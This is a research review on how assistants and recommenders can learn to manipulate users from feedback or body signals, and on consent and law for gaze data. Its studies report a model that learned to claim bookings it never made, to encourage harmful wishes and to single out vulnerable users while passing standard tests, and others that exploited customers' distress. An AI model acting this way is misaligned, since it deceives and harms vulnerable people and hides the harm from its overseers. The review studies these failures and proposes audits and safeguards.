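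The assistant comes closest to manipulation when it uses a firm tone to end a user's hesitation. If a woman can't decide between two lunch recipes, a firm tone may help her. If she is hesitating over a loan because something about it seems wrong, the same tone overrides a doubt that was protecting her, yet the assistant gets the same reward as it did for the recipes.

### Learning whom to manipulate

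Williams and colleagues gave the first detailed demonstration that a language model can learn such behavior from user feedback. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted only one or two turns and came from four settings.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned |
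|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking | A ticket, although the booking tool had failed | To claim that it had booked the ticket, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | Help deciding whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Answers to questions that revealed the user's views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

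Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement of their harmful wishes. Even when those few were 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them from their background information and encouraged those wishes, while behaving properly with everyone else. In the main version, the background implied that these users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting also emerged without such hints.

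Standard tests mostly missed the problem. Scores for sycophancy and toxicity often didn't change after training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored no differently from the original. When the model could write out private reasoning before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of it. It improved the model's scores on standard tests, however, which could give a developer false confidence. They also used GPT-4o-mini, another language model, to remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in therapy and politics the model still learned harmful behavior from borderline conversations the judge let through. In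 the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false claims about tickets, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead, which is harder to detect.

The main limitation is that the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward harmful answers. The experiment shows what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how many there are. The researchers also acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic, because simulated users who chose the harmful action went on to have a good experience.

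Studies with real people support parts of the finding. A study by Wen and colleagues from about the same time found that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who judge their answers to factual and coding questions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. People's odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful. None of these experiments trained a model on feedback from real vulnerable users, so the targeting has been shown only in simulation.

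Models can also exploit vulnerable people without being trained to. Jiang and colleagues gave 15 models instructions from a fictional company to promote whichever of two options the model did not recommend on its own. Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option, and 12 used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument. When an airline customer said money was extremely tight, one model cited that as a reason to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. This behavior isn't inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol, one of the newest models, promoted the company's option in at most about 2% of replies.

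### Distorted judgment in real conversations

The best evidence from ordinary use is a study that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2026. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 out of 100 million conversations a day. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. The risk was higher when users were in distress, emotionally attached to the assistant or dependent on it.

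Users usually asked for this. They wanted confirmation that people were persecuting them, verdicts on their partners, or messages to send word for word, and the assistant complied. Most of this is not clearly manipulation under the four criteria, because the influence was open and nothing in the study shows that the assistant was pursuing a goal of its own. But users gave these conversations more thumbs-up than average, as the first section described, so a developer who trained on those ratings would reward the assistant for complying with such requests.

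Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model, also called a reward model, favors disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the preference model to choose among the answers. Choosing from more answers didn't change the share of disempowering ones much. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, therefore didn't favor such answers the way raw ratings might have, but it didn't discourage them either.

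The share of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk rose during 2025. The cause is unclear. The models changed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in them, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

### Recommenders that change preferences

A recommender can steer people more slowly, through what it shows them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes drifted towards whatever they expected to see more of. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to satisfy. A recommender trained to maximize long-term engagement drove almost all of these users towards the same predictable taste.

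The researchers then added a penalty. They compared what users chose with the preferences users had at the start and with those they would have developed under random recommendations. The table shows how each recommender's selections scored.

| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
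| Long-term | 7.5 | −0.1 | −1.1 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 |

Without the penalty, the long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-term one, from items that users would at first have valued at roughly nothing. The penalty reduced that engagement by about 30%. As expected, the penalized recommender did well on the last two measures, because it had been trained on them. The method also worked when the recommender trained on a model of users learned from past clicks, which is a more useful result because no company can observe its users' preferences directly.

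The simulation was designed to reward recommenders for changing users' preferences, so it can't show how much real recommenders do this. The penalty also applies to any unusual change in preferences, including a change for the better.

### The argument that there is no neutral standard

The penalty works only if someone decides which preferences to measure against. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* argues that every way of deciding involves a moral choice. The argument runs as follows:

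1. People's preferences change, and AI systems can influence how they change.
2. To say which action is best, a developer therefore has to decide whether a person's past, present, future or hypothetical preferences count.
3. Every option either rewards some influence that people may object to or rules out almost everything the system could do.
4. The facts about what a person would prefer at each point don't determine which option is right.
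5. So no neutral standard can tell a developer which influence is acceptable.

The paper supports the third premise with small examples. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. If the system scores each theory by his preferences at the time, the first one it shows him scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so turning him into a believer yields a positive total by the third theory. Counting only his final preferences is worse because it ignores his original objection.

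Counting only a person's initial preferences protects Bob, but it would lock in the views of someone who already believed the theories. It can also make people miserable. Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life, and an assistant that followed his original wish would keep him writing. Judging the assistant against how preferences would have changed without it rules out helping people improve, and the assistant could still push Derek into poetry.

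Under the most cautious standard, the system may take an action only if all of a person's possible selves prefer it to inaction. In Bob's case, no action meets this standard, so the system must do nothing.

For the fourth premise, the paper notes that the same numbers can describe a case in which the influence seems good. Bob could hate exercise until a coach gets him started, and then love it.

One approach is to optimize systems only for immediate results. This removes slow manipulation but not clickbait, which works in a single step. Optimizing for longer-term results can help with clickbait, because people eventually stop trusting a site that disappoints them.

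Another reply is to ask people how they want to change. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask a user how much time she would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether she approves of how she has changed. This is probably the best practical option, because it leaves more of the choice to her. But it isn't neutral, because her approval may be a product of the influence and the platform profits more from some answers than from others.

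The paper's examples show that each standard fails in some cases, but not that it fails in a given product. A developer can also rule out the worst influence without a complete standard. For example, the man whose ticket the assistant never booked would object before, during and after the conversation. The paper's conclusion is cautiously hopeful, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

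### Reading a reaction before the decision

In the experiments with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, each user rated the model once, at the end of an exchange. A system that monitors pauses, pupils or facial expressions could get feedback after every sentence, which may add to the risk in three ways.

First, users can't easily withhold implicit signals such as changes in their pupils, even if they distrust the assistant and have stopped rating it.

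Implicit signals can also show an assistant which approach is persuading a user before she has made up her mind. Suppose each reaction is weak evidence that a firm tone is working, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Five such reactions in a row, if independent, would raise the probability from 50% to 88%. The assistant can easily recover from a wrong reading by trying another tone in the next sentence. It could therefore use these signals to steer a conversation even if they are too weak to train a good reward model.

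Hesitation may also reveal which users are easiest to influence. The model in the therapy experiment identified its targets from written background information. A long pause might identify such a user even if they had disclosed nothing.

The most direct test is *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-four participants each wore a virtual reality headset and had four conversations with a chatbot that argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the chatbot received data on the participant's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer the participant's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. Participants learned about the sensing only halfway through.

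Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the data and 2.33 when it did not. Across all four conversations, they moved towards the chatbot's position 25 of 47 times with sensing and 12 of 46 times without. After they learned about the sensing, the rating gap shrank to 0.33, but there was no clear sign that sensing moved their opinions less. One participant said that even then, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it".

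The experiment doesn't show that the body signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive. When the researchers turned sensing off, they also removed the instructions to infer the user's state and adapt to it, and those instructions alone could have changed how the chatbot argued. With sensing on, 68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% with sensing off, so it may have been more persuasive because it made more direct assertions. Giving the chatbot someone else's heart rate, with the same instructions, would separate the two explanations.

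Wei and colleagues cite large studies in which political messages tailored to the recipient worked hardly any better than strong generic ones. Those messages used fixed facts about people rather than live reactions, so the studies don't settle whether tailoring to live reactions would help more.

Developers are building the technology that this kind of steering would require, though for other purposes. *Aura* (2026) presents a system that adapts a language model's answer to the user's facial reactions while she is still reading or listening. *Towards Attention-Aware Large Language Models* (2025) proposes using eye tracking and brain signals to classify a user's attention into one of five states every five seconds, and adjusting the model's style to match. Both systems are meant to help the user, but a company could use the same methods to increase sales.

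A goodbye is another signal of what a user is about to do. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) studies companion apps that respond to a farewell with emotional pressure to stay. An app needs no sensor to detect this signal because the user says she is leaving.

The evidence so far is one small study of a chatbot told to use body signals, plus simulations of models trained on ratings. None of them trained an assistant on gaze, pauses or heart rate and found that it learned to steer people.

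### Removing the reward for changing people

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding long-run changes in users. A developer could reward each answer only for what happens right after it, and exclude return visits and total time spent. This would remove the news app's incentive to make its reader anxious. The developer would also have to apply the rule when choosing between versions, because a month-long engagement test would restore the incentive. Even then, the remedy wouldn't be enough, because the model in the booking setting learned to lie in two-turn conversations.

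Using real reactions in place of a reward model doesn't solve this either, because a user whose tastes the system has changed still gives real reactions. It does remove the reward model's own mistakes. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), on a video recommender, argues that signals from users reflect their real preferences and so reduce reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward. In its test, training on these signals raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for a reward model.

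Assistants meant to change people, such as tutors and coaches, need a reward for the change the user asked for. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a chatbot trained on user behavior. Its training counts signs of therapeutic progress as well as engagement, so the chatbot isn't rewarded just for keeping people talking. Its developers would have stopped their live test if distress or complaints had risen. A stopping rule like this is easy to adopt, but it would miss people who are content with a harmful change.

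### Keeping the sensor away from the argument

A developer could also separate the system that reads the user's reactions from the one that tries to persuade her. The sensing system might pass on only a simple message, such as "offer an explanation of paragraph three", and never a running estimate of how convinced she is. The persuading system then couldn't detect which argument was working on her.

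None of the studies here tested such a separation, and it has two weaknesses. If developers train both systems on the same outcome, the sensing system could learn to time its messages to help close a sale. Users also often reveal their state in words, so the assistant can learn that money is tight from a customer who says so, without the sensing system.

Wei and colleagues recommend simpler measures. An indicator should show when body signals are in use, and users should be able to turn sensing off without losing the service. Turning sensing off should remove both the signals and the instructions to adapt to them. A log of what the model received, and when, would let an outsider check this.

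### Testing and auditing for the people most at risk

Ordinary tests average over users, which hides a model that misbehaves with only a few of them. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and a model manipulates 90% of those users. Then 1.8% of all conversations are harmful, and an auditor who reads 100 at random has a 16% chance of seeing none of the harmful ones. Reading 100 conversations with vulnerable users would reveal about 90 harmful ones.

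Developers can simulate such users before release. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of messages that differ in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now." For each message, they measured how often a model used the customer's situation to pressure them, with and without the company's instructions. If the instructions raise that rate from 3% to 25% for poor customers and from 1% to 13% for comfortable ones, the increases are 22 and 12 percentage points. The 10-point difference measures how much the instructions make the model target poor customers.

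In nine open models, the measured effect was 10.4 points for lack of money and 6.7 for distress. It was −3.4 for customers who said they didn't understand the subject, so guesses about who is vulnerable can be wrong. Developers who train on user feedback should compare the model before and after training, using test users who resemble those in the training data. Williams and colleagues found that general tests missed the harm, probably because they didn't include the cues that triggered it.

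Simulated users cover only the weaknesses that testers think of, so developers also need to audit real conversations by group. Software can help search them. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognized exploitative sales pressure 79% of the time, while language models without such training averaged 62% at best. The test sets contained equal numbers of exploitative and ordinary replies. If only one in ten attempts to promote an option were exploitative, and the detectors were equally accurate on both kinds, about 29% of their flags would be right. The detectors also did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

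An audit should measure what happens to people as well as what the model writes. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 10,101 participants in which Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model tried to manipulate people didn't reliably predict how well it succeeded. A model that rarely tries could still do a lot of harm if it succeeds with the people least able to resist. But to find those people, the auditor has to know who is distressed, poor or isolated, and a manipulative assistant would use the same information.

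## Getting consent and meeting the law

A log of eye movements may already contain the personal information that would help an auditor find vulnerable users. Researchers have used eye tracking to infer people's identity, age, interests, emotions and certain medical conditions. A woman who lets a robot follow her gaze so that it can pass her a mug has not obviously agreed to those inferences.

### What gaze reveals beyond the task

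Of the things gaze can reveal about a person, the evidence is strongest for identity. Lohr, Proulx and Komogortsev (2024), in *Establishing a Baseline for Gaze-driven Authentication Performance in VR*, used recordings from 9,202 people wearing a virtual reality headset with eye tracking about as good as a consumer model's. They trained a neural network on some of these people and tested it on the rest. Using 20 seconds of a person's gaze following a jumping dot, the best version failed to recognize that person 2.4% of the time, at a threshold where it wrongly accepted a stranger once in 50,000 comparisons.

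A match therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 49,000. If the recording came from one of 1,000 employees, a match would be right about 98% of the time. Among a million users, about 20 strangers would also match, so a match would be right only about 5% of the time. Lohr and colleagues' rough projection is more pessimistic, with identification no better than guessing among 148,000 people. Gaze is therefore good for confirming someone's identity or picking them from a short list, but poor for identifying them in a large population.

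Accuracy also depends on what people are doing. Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis (2026), in *Through the looking glass*, identified 96.6% of 407 people from about 38 seconds of watching a video, but only 57.4% from reading. Everyone saw the same video, which made their eye movements easier to compare. Both results are far above the 0.2% expected from guessing.

Software can identify people from eye movements alone, but most other inferences also require knowing what they were looking at (*A privacy-preserving approach to streaming eye-tracking data*, 2021). The best evidence for such inferences concerns autism. *Development and Replication of Objective Measurements of Social Visual Engagement* reports two studies, with 1,089 young children in total, that compared a gaze test with diagnoses by expert clinicians. In the second study, the test detected 80.6% of the autistic children and correctly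 ruled out autism in 82.3% of the others.

That is strong evidence of a link, but a gaze log is not a diagnosis. If 3% of children in the general population were autistic and the test were equally accurate there, only about 12% of the children it flagged would be autistic. Results also vary with the method. *The Diagnostic Potential of Eye Tracking to Detect Autism Spectrum Disorder*, a systematic review, describes one test that wrongly flagged only 2% of children without autism but missed at least two thirds of autistic children.

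Evidence on age and other personal traits is weaker. In *VR ProfiLens*, Jarin, Figueira and colleagues (2026) recorded people using ten popular virtual reality apps and tried to infer facts about them from the processed sensor data available to developers. Gaze alone posed a low to moderate risk, lower than body, hand or face data. Interests are easier to infer if the system knows what was on the screen, but as earlier sections showed, much of the link between gaze and choice appears only just before the person acts.

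Emotion is the least reliable of these inferences. *Eye-Tracking Analysis for Emotion Recognition* found that a film's brightness affected viewers' pupils so much that the researchers had to remove this effect before they could use pupil size. This is harder to do in a home, where the developer can't control the lighting. Weak inferences can still hurt people, because a company may act on a wrong guess about someone's mood or health without telling them.

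### The argument that accepting terms is weak consent

The case against relying on general terms of service has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent requires that a person knows what she is giving and can refuse to give it.
2. People don't know what their gaze shows.
3. They can hardly control it.
4. Accepting general terms gives them neither the knowledge nor the control.
5. So accepting those terms is weak consent to the use of gaze.

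There is good support for the second premise. People can't see the patterns in their own eye movements that identify them. A company may also discover a new inference years after making a recording, so even an honest notice could not have listed it. The third premise is also largely true. Pupils widen and most blinks happen without any decision, and deliberately controlling one's gaze is tiring. One eye-tracking researcher, answering a questionnaire reported in *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025), wrote that "unconscious self-expression should be private".

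The first premise is too strong if it means that people must know everything their data could reveal. A patient can consent to a blood test without knowing what else a laboratory could find in her blood. Her consent is valid because the laboratory may run only the tests her doctor ordered. Enforceable limits on use can therefore make up for some of what a person doesn't know.

A user's lack of control over a signal matters less if she controls the sensor. For example, she can refuse to wear a heart monitor even though she can't stop her heartbeat. General terms of service usually lack a limit on how the company uses the data and a way to turn off the sensor without losing the whole product, but a company could add both.

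People read each other's faces all the time without asking. That supports letting a robot notice a glance at a mug and act on it without asking, provided it stores nothing, but it doesn't support keeping the recording to train a product without consent. A friend who notices a glance soon forgets most of it, and the person being watched can look back. A headset, by contrast, can record dozens of gaze points per second, keep them for years and combine them with other people's data.

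Users also benefit when a machine can respond to what they want without an explicit command. This is a good reason to offer gaze control, and a person who turns it on has shown that she wants that benefit. But faster help with a mug doesn't make up for an inference about her health, and training on her data may mostly benefit later customers.

Someone who can move little except her eyes may use them to write, speak and call for help. The hardest objection to strict limits on gaze data is that they could take this away from her or make it less accurate. Yet she also has the least power to refuse data collection, because turning off the tracker would leave her unable to communicate. Her case is therefore a reason to keep gaze control easily available and never make it conditional on agreeing to anything else. She also has to be able to operate the consent screen with her eyes.

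### Four separate permissions

For the woman and the robot arm, consent covers at least four things.

| Permission | What happens | What she needs to know | What refusing should cost her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A camera tracks her eyes | When it is on and where the data go | Gaze control, but not the joystick |
| Inference | Software concludes that she wants the mug | Which conclusions it draws | Features that need that conclusion |
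| Acting now | The arm moves towards the mug | What it may do without asking | Slower help |
| Training later | The company keeps the recording to improve its robots | Who keeps it, for how long, and what learns from it | Nothing |

Asking all four questions every time would backfire, because people who see too many requests stop reading them. Tracking her eyes, working out which object she wants and moving the arm can share one question, since gaze control needs all three. Training a model on her data needs a separate question, as does any inference that the task doesn't require, such as how tired she is. Consent to training is also the hardest to withdraw, because turning off the camera stops the recording but doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

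People usually get a clearer request for consent in a research study than in a product. Chang and colleagues, for example, recorded the gaze and mouse movements of workers who had agreed to it. They note that mouse data is already available at scale from real products. Browsers require the user's permission before a website can use the webcam, but not before it records the mouse pointer's position, so many people will never know that a site does this.

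### Data protection in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to a gaze recording if someone could reasonably link it to a person. Removing the person's name may not be enough, because eye movements identify people well in small groups. A company needs a legal basis for each use of the recording, such as consent, a contract or its legitimate interests.

Article 9 gives some data stronger protection, which usually means a company needs explicit consent to process it. Biometric data falls under Article 9 only when a company processes it to identify someone uniquely. So if a robot uses her gaze log to find the mug, Article 9 doesn't cover the log just because it could identify her. It would cover the log if the company used it to recognize her when she sat down.

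Under EU law, health data includes any personal data that reveals something about a person's health, and the EU's Court of Justice reads this definition broadly. In 2024 it held that online orders for pharmacy medicines count as health data even if no prescription is needed. A system that uses gaze to estimate whether a child is autistic would almost certainly be processing health data, even though many of its guesses would be wrong. It is less clear when a raw gaze log that nobody has analyzed for health becomes health data.

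The GDPR's rules on consent closely match the argument above. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A request for consent must be separate from other terms. If a company makes a service depend on consent to data use that the service doesn't need, it will struggle to show that the consent was freely given.

Developers don't always need consent to train AI. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, said that a company's legitimate interests can be a legal basis for training if the data is necessary and people's rights don't outweigh those interests. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar rule to the GDPR. Under either, a company would still have to consider people's reasonable expectations, and few people would expect a company to keep recordings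 of their eyes.

### The AI Act

Two bans in the EU's AI Act bear directly on implicit signals. Both have applied since February 2, 2025.

One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm condition narrows this a great deal. An assistant that tracked a customer's pupils to find the tone that would sell her a ruinous loan could fall under the ban, but using the same method to sell her an unnecessary phone case probably would not. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

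The other prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines from February 2025 limit this ban to inferences from biometric data, which includes the way someone types but not the text she writes. The ban would therefore cover software that judged an employee's mood from her typing rhythm, but not from her emails.

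The guidelines allow a school to use eye tracking to check whether a student in an online exam is looking at forbidden notes, because the software isn't inferring an emotion. They don't allow it to use emotion recognition to infer how interested or attentive students are. A school would need careful legal review before using an assistant that adapts to readers' attention, like those in the previous section.

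Outside work and education, the Act allows emotion recognition but regulates it. Its definition is broad, covering systems that infer "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, even if the data doesn't identify anyone. On a literal reading, this could include a robot that infers from a woman's gaze that she intends to pick up a mug. A system that only detects an obvious movement is not covered, so whether the Act covers the robot depends largely on whether it reports where she looked or what she wants.

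Under the Act's original timetable, from August 2, 2026, organizations using such systems had to inform the people exposed to them, and high-risk systems, including emotion recognition, faced stricter rules. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for this group until as late as December 2027. The proposal did not change the date of either ban. A developer should check the dates now in force before relying on the delay.

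### US state laws and UNESCO

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so protection depends on the state. Several states have passed laws on biometric data, and a few also protect "neural data", which comes from measuring nervous system activity. Most of these laws only partly cover eye tracking.

| State | What the law covers | Does it reach eye tracking? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Texas | Fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the retina, iris, hand or face | Probably not gaze direction alone; possibly the scans used to calculate it |
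| Washington | Consumer health data, including health inferences and behavior that identifies someone | Yes, if gaze identifies her or is used to infer her health |
| California | Personal information, with extra rights for biometric data used to identify people and for neural data | Yes as personal information; as biometric data if used to identify her; probably not as neural data |
| Colorado | Neural data used for identification, and biometric data | Probably only if used to identify her |
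| Connecticut | Neural data from the central nervous system | Not as neural data |
| Montana | Neural data, but not physical effects of neural activity such as pupil dilation | Not as neural data |

California's general definition of personal information is the broadest. As Jarin and colleagues quote it, it covers anything "reasonably capable of being associated with" a consumer or household, including inferences. But the state's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from nonneural information, and an eye tracker's output is almost certainly nonneural. Oddly, a camera that estimates attention from the eyes may therefore not get the special protection given to a headband that estimates it from brain activity.

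Laws also differ in who can enforce them. In Illinois, individuals can sue a company that collects their biometric data without written permission, which has made the law expensive to ignore. In Texas, only the state can bring a case.

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader. It covers neural data and other data that allows inferences about mental states, which would include eye tracking used for that purpose. It calls for explicit consent and transparency, and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor employees' productivity. The recommendation isn't binding, so it matters mainly as a model for future laws.

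### What companies promise

Apple has published the clearest limit on the use of gaze data. It says that its Vision Pro headset processes eye movements on the device and doesn't share where a user looks with Apple, apps or websites. When a user looks at a button and taps her fingers together, the app receives only the selection. The system also draws the highlight that follows her gaze, so the app can't use it to detect what she considered and rejected.

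Google's promises concern a different sensor, the camera. In November, the company described privacy protections for its smart glasses, which go on sale on December 10, 2026. *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that a light shows when the wearer takes a photo or video, and that the glasses should block recording if someone covers the light. When the wearer asks the Gemini assistant about a scene, software is supposed to hide bystanders' faces first. Google says it keeps those images out of AI training and ad targeting.

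These measures protect people near the glasses, who never accepted any terms. Pogorelec notes that the face redaction and covered-light detection are so far design intentions, and advises testing them before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. None of the measures covers the wearer's gaze, which would need its own rules if later glasses tracked it.

Chatbot makers mostly ask for consent to use conversations. In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats, with the switch set to yes by default. It said it would keep chats for up to five years for users who agreed. OpenAI also lets consumers turn off training on their ChatGPT conversations. In the EU, a switch set to yes by default doesn't count as consent, so a company that uses one there needs another legal basis.

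Most people would expect a setting about "chats" to cover what they typed and sent, but they may not expect it to cover a sentence they deleted, how long they hesitated or the fact that they gave up. A developer that trains on these implicit signals should say so next to the setting.

### When the employer is watching

Tracking is hardest to refuse at work. In April 2026, Meta told employees that it would record their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers, for example how they choose from a dropdown menu. Employees could not opt out at first, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) quotes a remark, first reported by The Verge, in which Meta's chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth told an employee that there was "no option to opt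 out" on a work laptop.

More than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the program. They worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that it would train their replacements. That spring, Meta had cut about 8,000 jobs, a tenth of its workforce, as The Straits Times reported in *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026). Roughly 2.5% of the remaining employees signed, but the others' silence doesn't show that they were willing, because people who have just watched colleagues lose their jobs have good reason to keep quiet.

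In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes or ask for an exemption, according to a memo described in Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026). Pausing helps an employee who needs to type a bank password, but it does less for someone who objects to the whole program. That person can ask for an exemption, but doing so reveals their objection to their employer.

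Later that month, Meta halted the program after an engineer found that people across the company could access the recordings, including private conversations. Meta had said it would use the data for no other purpose, but that commitment didn't limit who could open the files. In September, Business Standard reported that the program was still suspended and that Meta said participation would be optional if it returned. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data.

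The law protects employees unevenly. EU regulators doubt that employees can usually consent freely, because their employer has power over them, so a European employer would normally need a legal basis other than consent. The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions at work wouldn't apply to recordings like Meta's unless software used them for that purpose. In California, employees have the same privacy rights as consumers, including the right to be told what their employer collects, but these rights don't include a general right to refuse collection.

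A fairer program would pay volunteers to do sample tasks on separate computers with no private data on them. This would cost more and the tasks would be less natural. But choosing from dropdown menus is common enough that a company can observe it without recording everyone's work.

### Safeguards and where they fall short

Processing gaze on the device keeps raw recordings off company servers and suits robots and headsets that have to react quickly. The device still has to protect the data it stores, and it can also leak gaze information through its graphics workload. Many headsets save computing power by drawing sharp detail only where the user is looking, which makes the workload depend on her gaze. *EyeSpy* (2026) shows that measurements of rendering performance can reveal gaze, so blocking an app's access to the eye tracker is not enough to keep gaze private.

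Apps often need only a selection or a rough area, not an exact gaze point. In *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default*, Vimalkanth and Mitra (2026) tested how much harder it is to identify people from coarser gaze data. Among 36 people, software identified the right person from a single precise estimate of gaze direction 73% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. Replacing the estimate with one of 128 regions cut identification accuracy to 38%, while the average gaze error rose only from 7.1° to 7.4°.

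The coarser signal was therefore much more private with almost no drawback, but it was not anonymous. Each person's recordings all came from one session, so the software may have partly recognized how the headset sat on the person's face, and it could identify people less accurately on another day. The small difference between the precise estimate and the center of its region also identified people 62% of the time, so a device that sends only the region but logs the difference still carries much of the privacy risk.

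Another option is to blur the signal by adding noise or recording fewer gaze points per second, as Patergianakis and Lambrinoudakis suggest. They think the lower rates of today's consumer headsets may give some temporary anonymity. Lohr and colleagues' results make that doubtful, because their recordings had only 72 points per second. But their best results relied on calibration data about the shape of each person's eyes. Among models trained the same way, the failure rate at the strict threshold was 18% with that data and 93% without it. Withholding calibration data from apps would therefore protect people more than a modest cut in the recording rate, although software could still tell members of a household apart fairly well.

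Noise also makes gaze less useful for selecting small objects, which would be worst for people who depend on it. *Secure Storage and Privacy-Preserving Scanpath Comparison via Garbled Circuits in Eye Tracking* (2026) offers a way to calculate how similar two gaze paths are while both stay encrypted, for research that compares recordings between laboratories. This protects the recordings, but the similarity score can still reveal information.

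A separate opt-in for training lets people use a product without agreeing to have their data used to improve it. Even if only 2% of a million users opted in, that would be 20,000 people, far more than the 59 workers in Chang and colleagues' dataset. A bigger problem than low uptake is that volunteers may differ from other users. Paying a random sample of users to take part would reduce this bias, though people could still decline.

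People can correct what a system has inferred about them if they can see it, as with CIPHER's written preferences. But nobody could read or correct the list of numbers a neural network uses to recognize someone's eye movements. A company can also leave out the inferences people would object to, so an outside auditor should compare what people are shown with what the system stores.

Deleting a recording is simple if the company knows where all the copies are. Removing its influence from a trained model is much harder, and usually the only sure way is to retrain the model without it. A company can make deletion more effective by waiting before it trains on new recordings, so that people have time to change their minds, and by recording which data went into each model. Someone who withdraws after training can keep her data out of the next version, but the current one may stay in use for months.
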